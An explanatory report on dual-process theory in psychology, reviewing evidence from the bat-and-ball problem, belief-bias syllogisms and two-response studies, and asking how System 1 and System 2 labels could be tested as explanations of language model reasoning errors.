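# Is dual-process theory a useful lens on language model failures of reasoning?

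## What is dual-process theory, and how does a language model produce an answer?

Dual-process theory is a family of accounts in psychology that divide human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Psychologists use it mainly to explain why people make mistakes on problems they are able to solve. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed its terms to describe the errors of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

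The standard example is a puzzle about prices. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Call its price x. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and the two prices have to add up to the total:

x + x + 1.00 = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but almost everyone thinks of 10 cents first. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2002) explained that 10 cents comes to mind because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size. This answer is easy to check, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. Even so, Kahneman reported that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave a wrong answer.

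Ten cents is the lure, the wrong answer that the problem is designed to make tempting. A problem with a lure is called a conflict item. Removing the words "more than the ball" turns the puzzle into a no-conflict item, because the bat then costs $1.00 and the tempting answer of 10 cents is correct. Experimenters compare the two kinds of item to distinguish errors caused by the lure from ordinary arithmetic errors.

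Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined the puzzle with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). One says that 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The lure is 100 minutes and the correct answer is 5. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is how many days it took to cover half the lake. The lure is 24 days and the correct answer is 47. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third solved none of the three puzzles and 17% solved them all.

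Hard arithmetic does not explain these errors. Frederick's respondents did far better on a problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The equation has the same form as in the bat-and-ball problem and the numbers are more awkward (the bagel costs 12 cents), but no answer springs to mind. On the CRT itself, the intuitive wrong answers were the most common errors. Some respondents had crossed out "10 cents" beside "5 cents" in the margin, and none had done the reverse.

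Beliefs can act as lures too. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, worked with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. They told participants to assume that the premises were true and asked whether the conclusion necessarily followed. One of their sets, with "cheap" in place of "inexpensive", makes four arguments out of two pairs of premises and two conclusions:

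| Premises | Believable conclusion: some addictive things are not cigarettes | Unbelievable conclusion: some cigarettes are not addictive |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Valid | Invalid |
| No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Invalid | Valid |

The believable conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, follows from the upper premises because the cheap addictive things cannot be cigarettes. It does not follow from the lower premises, because both could be true in a world where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and there the conclusion would be false. It is still tempting to call the argument valid, because everybody knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Belief bias is this tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. In the first experiment, 24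 students were right 92% of the time when belief and logic agreed and 27% of the time when they conflicted. The difference in accuracy, here 65 percentage points, is the content effect.

### Type 1 and Type 2 processes

Dozens of authors have proposed two kinds of thinking, but their lists of how the two differ do not match. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reduces these lists to a few defining features. A Type 1 process is autonomous, which means that it runs whenever its trigger appears. It makes little demand on working memory, the limited store in which people briefly hold and manipulate information. A Type 2 process depends on working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition apart from one's beliefs. For example, a person is decoupling when they work out what would follow if no addictive things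 were cheap, while knowing that some are.

Evans and Stanovich treat the remaining contrasts as only typical, so a process can depart from any of them and still belong to its type. Type 1 processes are usually fast, parallel, nonconscious and associative, while Type 2 processes are usually slow, serial, conscious and rule-based. Evans and Stanovich also warn against three common beliefs: that Type 1 processing causes all biases, that Type 2 processing always gives correct answers, and that a fast response must be a Type 1 response. With long practice, applying a difficult rule can become a Type 1 process that is fast and correct. The distinction between defining and typical features matters for comparisons with machines, because a computer's speed is easy to measure but is only a correlate of processing type, and it is much less obvious what would count as a machine's working memory.

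To explain errors, Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, add a sequence to these definitions, called the default-interventionist model. A Type 1 process first supplies a default answer, which the person then monitors with varying care. If the person doubts it, Type 2 processing may override the default by suppressing it and substituting another answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, the person might first think of 10 cents, find on checking that the total would be $1.20, and then use algebra to get 5 cents.

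People can fail by never doubting their first answer, or by doubting it but lacking the ability or patience to find a better one. Kahneman emphasized the first failure because he thought monitoring was normally lax and let many mistaken intuitions pass unchecked. Frederick's results on the bat-and-ball problem fit that view, since nearly everyone who avoided "10 cents" answered "5 cents". According to Evans and Stanovich, low confidence in the first answer, a disposition to check intuitions, and cognitive ability all make an override more likely.

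The sequence is one of several versions of the theory. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) describes a newer group of versions, which this report calls the hybrid model. In these, Type 1 processing can produce both the correct answer and the lure, and their relative strength determines what happens next.

### From the selection task to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*

Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed two types of thought in 1975, after experiments with Wason's selection task. Their theory did not yet include the idea that deliberation corrects intuition. In the task, the participant usually sees four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, and is told the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The participant must then choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule. About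 one person in ten gets this right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the symbols that the rule mentions.

Wason and Evans noticed that participants gave logical-sounding reasons for selections they seemed to have made by simply matching symbols. Evans and colleagues later summarised the proposal as the idea that the thinking people put into words is mostly of a different type from the thinking that determines their response. In this early version of the theory, deliberate thought mainly justified an answer already given. In the default-interventionist model, its role was to correct intuitive answers.

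Keith Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999. Kahneman used them in his Nobel lecture, Frederick used them to introduce the CRT in 2005, and Kahneman's 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* introduced them to the general public. By then, Stanovich and Evans had gone back to the older terms, Type 1 and Type 2, because "System 1" suggests a single mechanism in the brain. Type 1 processes include emotional responses, implicit learning and overpractised skills, which may have little in common except their autonomy. Most writers on AI kept "System 1" and "System 2".

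### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an adjustment from that token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

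To produce a whole answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, gives the standard formula. The probability of an answer y to an input x is a product with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

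An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 forward passes, and every token already written is part of the input to the next pass.

If a model must answer the bat-and-ball problem with only a number, it has to do all the work in the few passes that produce that number. If it writes out the equation first, later passes can use it. Intermediate text like this is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one trained to write long chains of thought before it answers.

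The layers of a language model run one after another, so even a direct reply has earlier and later stages. The distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 processing can therefore be applied within a single pass, as well as between a direct reply and a chain of thought. In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, Prystawski and Goodman asked people to infer the state of one light from another in a chain of five, and gave some of them a five-second limit. They then trained small eight-layer models on the same task and imitated the time limit by reading the models' predictions from earlier layers. With this limit, the models still went through every step, but used fewer layers at each one. In most writing about System 1 and System 2 in AI, a model "thinks fast" when it writes no steps at all. The evidence needed to test a claim that a model thinks fast depends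 on which meaning is intended.

Researchers have four main ways to look inside a forward pass or interfere with it. The logit lens applies the model's final prediction step to an intermediate layer to get a provisional next token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as whether an argument is valid, from the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute). In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another to see which ones change the answer. Steering adds a vector to the activations to change what the model does.

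### System 1 and System 2 in AI

AI researchers were using dual-process terms before chatbots wrote out their reasoning. Roitman recounts that Grady Booch and colleagues argued that human-level AI would need both fast pattern matching and deliberate reasoning. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio proposed that deep learning mostly supplied System 1. On that view, System 2 was still missing, and engineers would have to design architectures for it.

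Once language models could answer either directly or after a chain of thought, researchers began calling the first mode System 1 and the second System 2. According to *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026), they did so because direct answers show the errors of judgment that psychologists associate with System 1, and extended reasoning largely avoids them. That is a reasonable basis for the names, but calling direct answers System 1 because of their errors doesn't explain why the errors occur.

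In 2026 companies began to sell decision models, which assign a probability to each of a set of options instead of generating text. Examples are Jev from TypeSafe AI, Decision-1 from Microsoft and d1 from Liquid AI. Developers call them "System One models" because they decide without writing any reasoning first.

Kaltenpoth and colleagues derived a prediction from the name and tested it by having the three models shop in a simulated online grocery, choosing between two products in each of six categories. In some runs the shop had preselected one product, a nudge that is supposed to work on automatic processing. In others a label said that the product had the highest customer satisfaction, which is supposed to work on reflection. They predicted that preselection would have the stronger effect, and it did. The models bought the target product in 97.5% to 99.9% of cases when it was preselected,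 75% to 96% when it carried the label, and 47% to 49% when there was no nudge.

The prediction could have failed, which counts in its favour, but the result only weakly supports the analogy. In an earlier experiment that Kaltenpoth and colleagues adapted, agents built on language models followed the label slightly more often than the preselection (96% against 92%) even at the lower reasoning setting. The absence of lengthy reasoning therefore does not by itself produce the System 1 pattern. Another, more mundane explanation is that a preselected product needs no click.

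With the new products, the labels have also switched. Roitman reserves System 1 for models that decide in one or a few forward passes, and calls ordinary language models "System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token. So a chatbot that replies "10 cents" without any working is an example of System 1 in the research that Kaltenpoth and colleagues summarise, but a System 2 machine in Roitman's handbook. Roitman uses the terms as an analogy to sort architectures by how they compute, and does not claim that any network works like a human mind. Neither usage depends on working memory or autonomy, which Evans and Stanovich use to distinguish the two types.

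## How well does the theory hold up in people?

In the default-interventionist model, a lure comes to mind before the correct answer and competes with it. Psychologists have strong evidence of the competition, but the order is much more doubtful because many people who solve problems with lures seem to have the correct answer from the start.

### Belief bias and time pressure

The belief-bias experiment with 24 students was the first of three that Evans and colleagues ran. Each figure in the table is the percentage of participants who judged that kind of argument valid. If every participant reasoned perfectly, the figures would be 100 in the first two columns and 0 in the last two.

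| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

The later experiments ruled out some mundane explanations for belief bias. In the first experiment, participants read the premises within a passage of about 80 words and had to explain each answer. In the second, one group saw only the premises and another gave no explanations, but neither change made a detectable difference. Participants in the third were told to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, and belief bias was still large.

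Logic affected the answers too, especially when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the second experiment, validity raised acceptance by 49 percentage points for unbelievable conclusions and by 20 for believable ones. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is selective scrutiny, in which people accept a conclusion they believe and check the logic only when the conclusion looks wrong. The other is misinterpreted necessity, in which people have trouble with conclusions that the premises allow but do not prove, and rely on belief instead.

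Selective scrutiny is close to the default-interventionist model, but Evans and colleagues favoured the explanation that logical and nonlogical processes compete within each person. In the third experiment, everyone judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 people who accepted one argument, 9 also accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected that argument, 8 accepted the other. The same person could evidently follow logic on one problem and belief on the next.

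If belief supplies a fast answer and logic a slow one, hurrying people should increase belief bias. In 2005, Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes found that participants who had to answer each syllogism within 10 seconds showed more belief bias, and made fewer logically correct decisions, than participants under standard conditions. Consistent with this, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) found in *When logic and belief collide* that the most belief-biased participants answered quickly.

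However, the effect of time pressure is not entirely consistent. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite a 2009 experiment by Evans, Handley and Bacon in which showing the problems for less time did not increase belief bias. Correct answers are slow and become less common under time pressure, which suggests that they take time. But this doesn't show that people who answered correctly thought of the lure first. They might have started with the logic and never considered the lure.

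### Asking for two answers

To find out what people think of first, Valerie Thompson and colleagues began asking them to answer each problem twice. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, combined this two-response paradigm with obstacles to deliberation. In the version that later studies mostly use, a trial runs as follows:

1. The participant memorises a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid. Holding it in mind occupies working memory, which Type 2 processing needs.
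2. The problem appears, and the participant has a few seconds to give the first answer that comes to mind.
3. The participant picks the dot pattern out of four alternatives.
4. The problem appears again, and the participant can think for as long as they like before giving a final answer.

Participants also rate their confidence after each answer. Bago and De Neys set the deadline at 3 seconds because a separate group, asked only to read the problems and click on any answer, averaged 2.6 seconds for syllogisms and 2.9 for the other task. They discarded trials in which a participant missed the deadline or picked the wrong pattern.

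The other task used base rates, the proportions of different groups in a sample. For example, a sample contains 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and a person drawn from it is funny. Is this person more likely to be a clown or an accountant? The description fits the stereotype of a clown, but an accountant is more likely given the base rates.

Bago and De Neys ran four experiments, with 419 participants in total. The first only told people to answer quickly, the second added the deadline, the third used the dots without a deadline, and the fourth used both and kept the memory load on during the final answer as well. The average results for conflict items were:

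| First answer, then final answer | Syllogisms | Base-rate problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 48.1% | 56.7% |
| Wrong, then correct | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| Correct, then correct | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| Correct, then wrong | 3.6% | 3.2% |

The default-interventionist model predicts the first two rows. People often gave the lure as their first answer and kept it, and a few corrected it, usually after a longer pause. The third row is a problem for the model because, among trials that ended with a correct answer, the first answer was already correct in 87.6% of cases for syllogisms and 74.8% for base-rate problems.

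With only two options, some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys reply that people did much better on no-conflict items and tended to repeat the same pattern from one conflict item to the next, which guessers would not do. If the 23% of first answers that were wrong on no-conflict syllogisms were all unlucky guesses, there should have been about as many lucky ones, enough to explain at most roughly half of the correct first answers to conflict syllogisms. By the same calculation, lucky guesses would explain at most about a quarter for base-rate problems. Guessing therefore weakens the result for syllogisms considerably but does not remove it.

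Another objection is that three seconds might be enough for a little deliberation. If so, the deadline and load should have reduced the share of answers that were correct both times. For syllogisms, that share instead rose from 35% with instructions alone to 50% with both deadline and load. More guessing could explain some of the increase, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that working memory was producing the correct first answers.

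*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) applied the method to the bat-and-ball problem. Across seven studies, more than half of the correct final answers followed a correct first answer. The share matters less than the fact that some people could answer "5 cents" at first, under a deadline and a memory load.

These results change the explanation of why more able people do better. It is mostly because their intuitions are better, rather than because they are better at catching and correcting their mistakes, as the older view held. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with giving a correct first answer and at 0.22 with correcting a wrong one.

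The pattern even appears in tasks that psychologists use to measure self-control. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the ink colour. Adults read automatically, so the standard explanation is that they must suppress the word before they can name the colour. *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow* describes a two-response version in which people had to give their first answer within 750 milliseconds while remembering six digits. On conflict items, 67% of first answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four colours. In 71% of the trials that ended correctly, the first answer was already right. However, participants missed the deadline on over a third of conflict trials, and the 71% figure falls to 47% if every missed deadline counts as a wrong first answer. The same general pattern appeared in the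 Flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while its neighbours point the other way.

Deliberation still helps. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which time pressure and similar constraints reduced accuracy on a range of classic bias problems from 62% to 52%. The drop is real, but accuracy should have fallen much further if correct answers depended on deliberation.

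### Doubting an answer and keeping it

Two-response studies mainly concern people who get the answer right. Conflict detection studies test whether people who give the lure sense that something is wrong. Suppose someone reads a description of a person drawn from a sample of 995 accountants and 5 clowns and answers "clown", then gives the same answer to the same description when the numbers are reversed. The first answer is the lure and the second is correct. Only the numbers changed, so a difference in confidence or speed has to come from them.

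In most of the studies De Neys reviews, people were slower and less confident when they gave the lure on a conflict item than when they answered a matched no-conflict item. The difference often persisted under time pressure or memory load, so it probably does not depend on deliberation. Bago and De Neys describe similar evidence from Simon Handley and colleagues, whose participants had to judge only whether a conclusion was believable. They were slower and made more mistakes when believability conflicted with logical validity, even though they had no reason to consider validity. Thompson (2018) sees such findings as a challenge to any theory that identifies belief with fast thinking and logic with slow thinking.

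What people are detecting is less clear. De Neys acknowledges several studies that found no sign of conflict detection. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* argues that many people who seem to use base rates properly may also rely on statistically irrelevant information, and that lower confidence may reflect faulty intuitions about statistics. A number as extreme as 995 might attract attention even if the person doesn't understand why it matters. Conflict detection is therefore good evidence that people notice something besides the lure, but weaker evidence that they have worked out the correct answer.

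People who doubt their answer also don't always correct it. Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, report 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem. They tried many ways of making people reflect, but participants often still answered "10 cents". Many kept their answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, who summarises the studies in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, notes that nearly half of online participants still answered "10 cents" after being told that it was wrong.

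These results don't fit well with the idea that intuition is careless and deliberate checking is competent. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain them, since almost all adults can add $1.10 and 10 cents. Meyer and Frederick conclude that Type 1 processes often seem to override or corrupt Type 2 processes, whereas the theory usually describes Type 2 overriding Type 1.

They also question whether the lure is a typical intuition. Most people seem to reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and they are often aware of doing so. This is a problem for popular accounts in which intuitions are unconscious, but less of one for Evans and Stanovich, who do not make unconsciousness a defining feature.

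Meyer and Frederick are not persuaded that most correct answers are intuitive either. As Byrd explains, both sides accept that some people solve the problem without reflection, but disagree about how often this happens and how they do it. When Byrd and his colleagues had participants think aloud, the share of correct answers given without apparent reflection varied from about 20% to 80%, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem. Someone who answers "5 cents" at once may have solved the equation very quickly, used a shortcut, or remembered the puzzle.

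### The hybrid model and its critics

De Neys uses this evidence against what he calls the exclusivity assumption, the idea that Type 1 processing cannot produce the correct answer to a conflict item. He also makes a conceptual argument that would hold even if the experimental results were less clear. It starts from the question of how people know when to deliberate.

The usual answer is that Type 2 processing monitors the intuitive answer and steps in when it finds a conflict. But if only Type 2 processing can produce the correct answer, there is nothing for the intuition to conflict with until Type 2 processing has already run. The decision to deliberate would then depend on the result of deliberating. De Neys argues that the proposed repairs fail for similar reasons:

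- If a cheap, low-effort form of deliberation can find the conflict, the correct answer did not need much effort after all.
- A separate monitoring system would still have to wait for the deliberate answer before it could compare the two.
- If both types of processing always run together, people lose the saving in effort that was supposed to explain why they have two.

A theorist can avoid this difficulty by saying that people never switch to deliberation on their own, but then it is hard to explain why some people solve the problems.

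In De Neys's version of the hybrid model, each of the two intuitive answers has a strength between 0 and 1. Strength depends mainly on practice. A rule that once took effort, such as comparing fractions, can become automatic after years of schooling. The difference in strength between the two intuitions, I₁ and I₂, determines the person's uncertainty:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

If U rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Deliberation changes the strengths and stops when U falls below the threshold again.

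Suppose, with invented numbers for the bat-and-ball problem, that the threshold is 0.6. For Ann, "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.2, so U is 0.3. She answers "10 cents" without deliberating, though a little less confidently than if "5 cents" had no strength. For Ben the strengths are reversed, and he answers "5 cents" straight away. For Carla they are 0.8 and 0.6, so U is 0.8 and she stops to think. If she notices that a 10-cent ball would make the total $1.20, the strength of "10 cents" might drop to 0.1. U is then 0.5, and she settles on "5 cents". She could instead look for reasons to keep her first answer, since deliberation in this model can justify a lure as well as suppress it.

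The model accounts for correct first answers, doubt among people who give the lure, and occasional corrections. But it can account for almost anything if a researcher infers the strengths from the answers they are supposed to explain. Testing the model requires measuring or manipulating strength separately, for instance by training people on a rule and predicting how their first answers will change.

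Sherman and Klein (2023) raise a related objection in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*. Considerable behavioural and brain evidence suggests that monitoring for conflict takes attention and effort. De Neys could reply that an automatic version of the process was at work, but if unmeasured Type 1 processing is always available as an explanation, no result could refute the model. They also point out that the features of each type do not always occur together. An experienced driver, for example, drives with little effort but still intentionally. They advise identifying the separate processes in a task and testing the conditions under which each one works, without sorting them into two types.

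De Neys partly replies to this criticism by finding the same fault in the older theory. No one has specified how many seconds of thought, or how much memory load, separates intuition from deliberation, so a defender of exclusivity can dismiss any fast correct answer as the product of a little deliberation. De Neys accepts that experiments alone cannot settle the matter and also relies on the switching argument. This seems a fair defence against the older theory, but it doesn't rule out Sherman and Klein's proposal to drop the two types altogether.

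Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, accepts much of the critique but separates producing an answer from selecting it. Even if intuition produces both "5 cents" and "10 cents", people might still usually choose one of them through deliberation. The switching argument does not rule this out. The two-response results count against a strict version of this view, because people often select the correct answer under pressure, but it could still be true that some answers are more likely than others to be selected through deliberation.

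The most far-reaching objection comes from Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*. He agrees that exclusivity is wrong, but argues that De Neys's model keeps the mistake that led to it. An experiment in which one process interferes with another gives little information about how the second works on its own. In the Stroop task, for example, people who say "red" when the word "red" is printed in blue ink can still see blue, and their errors do not show how colour vision works. Similarly, someone who accepts an invalid argument with a believable conclusion may still be capable of the logic. A fast correct answer is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from a grasp of validity or from a cue that happens to correlate with validity. To find out how people process logic, researchers also need problems without a lure, such as arguments about invented categories.

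### Could a single process explain belief bias?

De Neys says his argument applies whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. Other researchers doubt that belief bias requires two kinds of processing. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that it could be a simple response bias, in which believable conclusions make people more willing to say "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

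Their argument uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can distinguish two things from how willing they are to say "yes". Suppose that each argument feels more or less strong. The strengths of invalid arguments are spread in a bell curve around 0 and those of valid arguments around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A person accepts every argument above some cutoff. Now let belief change only the cutoff, so that it is lower for believable conclusions:

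| Conclusion | Cutoff | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | −0.5 | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| Unbelievable | 1.0 | 50% | 16% | 34 points |

The percentages are much like those in the experiments of Evans and colleagues. Logic even seems to matter more for unbelievable conclusions, although this imaginary person distinguishes valid from invalid arguments equally well in both rows. The gap between acceptance of valid and invalid arguments is smaller in the upper row, for believable conclusions, only because acceptance of valid arguments there is already close to 100%.

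The interaction is larger in the real data, with differences of 24 and 47 points in the third experiment. A cutoff model can match all four percentages if the strengths of valid arguments vary about 1.6 times as much as those of invalid ones, but it then has four adjustable numbers for four results, so the match is not evidence for the model. Dube and colleagues therefore collected confidence ratings. These show how acceptance of valid and invalid arguments would change over a range of cutoffs, and let researchers estimate accuracy separately from response bias.

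Later work suggests that response bias and differences in reasoning accuracy both contribute to the content effect. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, used the same kind of analysis and found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. Time and cognitive ability also influenced the effect. Trippas's thesis, *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, describes the effect on accuracy as motivated reasoning, a tendency to reason better when the conclusion is unbelievable. Response bias can therefore produce much of the content effect, and perhaps all of it on easy problems, but probably not all of it on hard ones.

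Rachel Stephens, John Dunn and Brett Hayes have challenged dual-process theory more generally with state-trace analysis and related methods. They compare two kinds of judgment about the same arguments, such as whether a conclusion necessarily follows and whether it is plausible. If both judgments depend on one underlying quantity, nothing that raises one should lower the other, so plotting them against each other should give a single rising curve of any shape. Points clearly off the curve would require a second quantity. In 2018 Stephens, Dunn and Hayes concluded that one dimension of argument strength, with a separate cutoff for each judgment, explained the data better than the two-dimensional models they tested.

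This undermines a common argument for two processes, that some factors affect judgments of validity and plausibility differently. It does not prove that there is only one process, since two processes that rise and fall together would also produce a single curve. It also does not explain why someone changes an answer after thinking longer.

### What is secure enough to apply to models

The human results that are safest to apply to language models are those that don't depend on these disputes. Dual-process and single-process theorists both accept that people make many more errors on conflict items than on matched no-conflict items, and that their errors tend to be the lure answer. Comparing models with people requires the same matched items. For belief bias, it also requires all four combinations of validity and believability, since a general readiness to say "valid" can look like poor reasoning.

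Limiting people's time and working memory usually lowers their accuracy, by around ten percentage points in the largest comparison. Studies also often find that people are less confident in the lure, the tempting wrong answer, though the cause is uncertain. Either effect could serve as a human benchmark if researchers can find a convincing equivalent in a machine.

The least secure part of dual-process theory is its best-known claim, that people start with a wrong intuition and then correct it by deliberating. In the bat-and-ball problem, people who correctly answer "5 cents" often didn't have to correct an initial "10 cents", and people who deliberate may end up defending the wrong answer. So a model that answers correctly without written reasoning would not, for that reason alone, be unlike a human reasoner.

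## What would the theory have to predict about models?

A language model that answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem makes the same mistake as many people. To explain the mistake with dual-process theory, a researcher has to say which part of the model's computation is the Type 1 process, then derive a prediction that an experiment could contradict. The theory offers little help with the first step. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (2026) calls the default-interventionist model "empirically fruitful" but argues that the mechanism by which the two types of process interact is still unclear. Anyone who applies the theory to a neural network therefore has to supply a mechanism.

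### Circular explanations

The easiest way to make the theory unfalsifiable is to call an answer intuitive because it is wrong, and then explain the error by saying the answer was intuitive. Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball problem with 12 cents. Nobody has proposed 12 cents as a tempting answer, but a researcher could still attribute it to fast pattern matching. If the model gave the correct answer, 5 cents, the researcher could attribute that to deliberation, so no answer could count against the theory.

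Psychologists have also inferred the type of processing from whether an answer is correct. The online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes a 2012 passage in which Jonathan Evans calls this inference a fallacy. A definition can encourage it, as when Roitman lists "biases, heuristics" as the error profile of System 1.

The remedy is to specify the lure before testing the model, as the CRT does. If the lure is "10 cents", a model that answers "12 cents" has made some other error, which does not support the theory.

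Even with the lure fixed, the theory can still avoid refutation. Gorelik (2025), in *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation*, applies it to experiments in which reasoning models solved increasingly hard puzzles. The models wrote more as difficulty rose, then abruptly wrote less as their accuracy collapsed. Gorelik interprets this as a rational withdrawal of effort, and compares it to the pupils of people memorising digits, which widen as the load grows and narrow once it exceeds their capacity. Lawsen, a critic of the experiments, argued that many of the failures were artefacts, because models had run into output limits and some of the puzzles had no solution. Gorelik argues that this criticism makes the dual-process interpretation more compelling, since the models may have recognised that writing out every move was impractical. On this reasoning, the results would support the theory whether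 the collapse was real or an artefact.

Gorelik presents the paper as a hypothesis and makes predictions that could fail. One is that "rest" should restore a model's performance after hard problems. If rest means a pause, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because the model resumes with the same weights and the same input. If it means solving easy problems in between, the input changes, and a recovery could have several explanations.

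### Failing to override and not knowing the answer

According to the essay that quotes Evans, a person can override a lure only if they recognise that the situation calls for a correction, know a better procedure, and have learned to connect the two. A model that lacks the procedure will therefore get the problem wrong however long it deliberates.

Researchers can test whether a model can carry out the procedure by giving it a problem that requires the procedure but has no tempting wrong answer, such as Frederick's banana-and-bagel problem. If the model solves problems like that but still answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, a failed override is a plausible explanation. If it fails on both, missing knowledge is a simpler explanation.

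The answer format also matters, because a model may be able to solve the equation in writing but not in the few forward passes that produce a bare number. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes this kind of gap as a dissociation between competence and performance. Researchers should therefore pose the lure-free problem both with and without written reasoning.

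Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, try to separate knowledge from reasoning using accuracy alone. They had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions, once with a single letter and once after written reasoning, and defined:

knowledge = accuracy of direct answers

reasoning = accuracy after written reasoning − accuracy of direct answers

On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 19.0 percentage points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 3.0 in political science. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors in fact-heavy subjects come from missing facts, which reasoning cannot supply. That is plausible, but no result could contradict their definitions, because any two accuracies yield a "knowledge" score and a "reasoning" score. The definitions also count an answer as knowledge when the model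 works it out within a forward pass.

Their measure of correction should be compared with chance. After written reasoning, the smallest model, LLaMA 1B, corrected 29% of its wrong answers but changed 53% of its right answers to wrong ones, which left its accuracy at 35%. Picking one of the four options at random would correct 25% of wrong answers, so much of this correction could be chance. The reasoning model QwQ 32B corrected 55%, which is well above chance. But these questions have no tempting wrong answer identified in advance, so a corrected answer is not evidence that the model overrode one.

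### Three ways to map the theory onto a model

One mapping places both types of process inside a single forward pass, with early layers supplying a default answer that late layers may override. On a conflict item, the logit lens should then show the lure ahead of the correct answer in the middle layers, with the correct answer overtaking it later if the model gets the item right. The mapping fails if the correct answer leads as soon as any answer is readable, or if wrong answers that don't tempt people lead early as often as lures do. It is also awkward because the late layers always run, so nothing in a forward pass obviously corresponds to deciding whether to deliberate.

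Differences between layers are not enough to support this mapping. Yang and colleagues compared each layer's activity under their two prompts and found that it stayed similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. They concluded that knowledge retrieval happens mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. But the comparison only shows where activity under the two prompts starts to differ, not which answer comes first.

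The more common mapping treats direct answers as Type 1 and written reasoning as Type 2. It is closer to Evans and Stanovich's definition, because the text a model writes can serve as working memory. If the mapping is right, written reasoning should reduce errors that match the lure more than it reduces other errors, and interfering with the reasoning should bring those errors back. The mapping fails if direct answers match the lure no more often than they make other comparable errors, or if written reasoning helps equally on problems with and without a lure.

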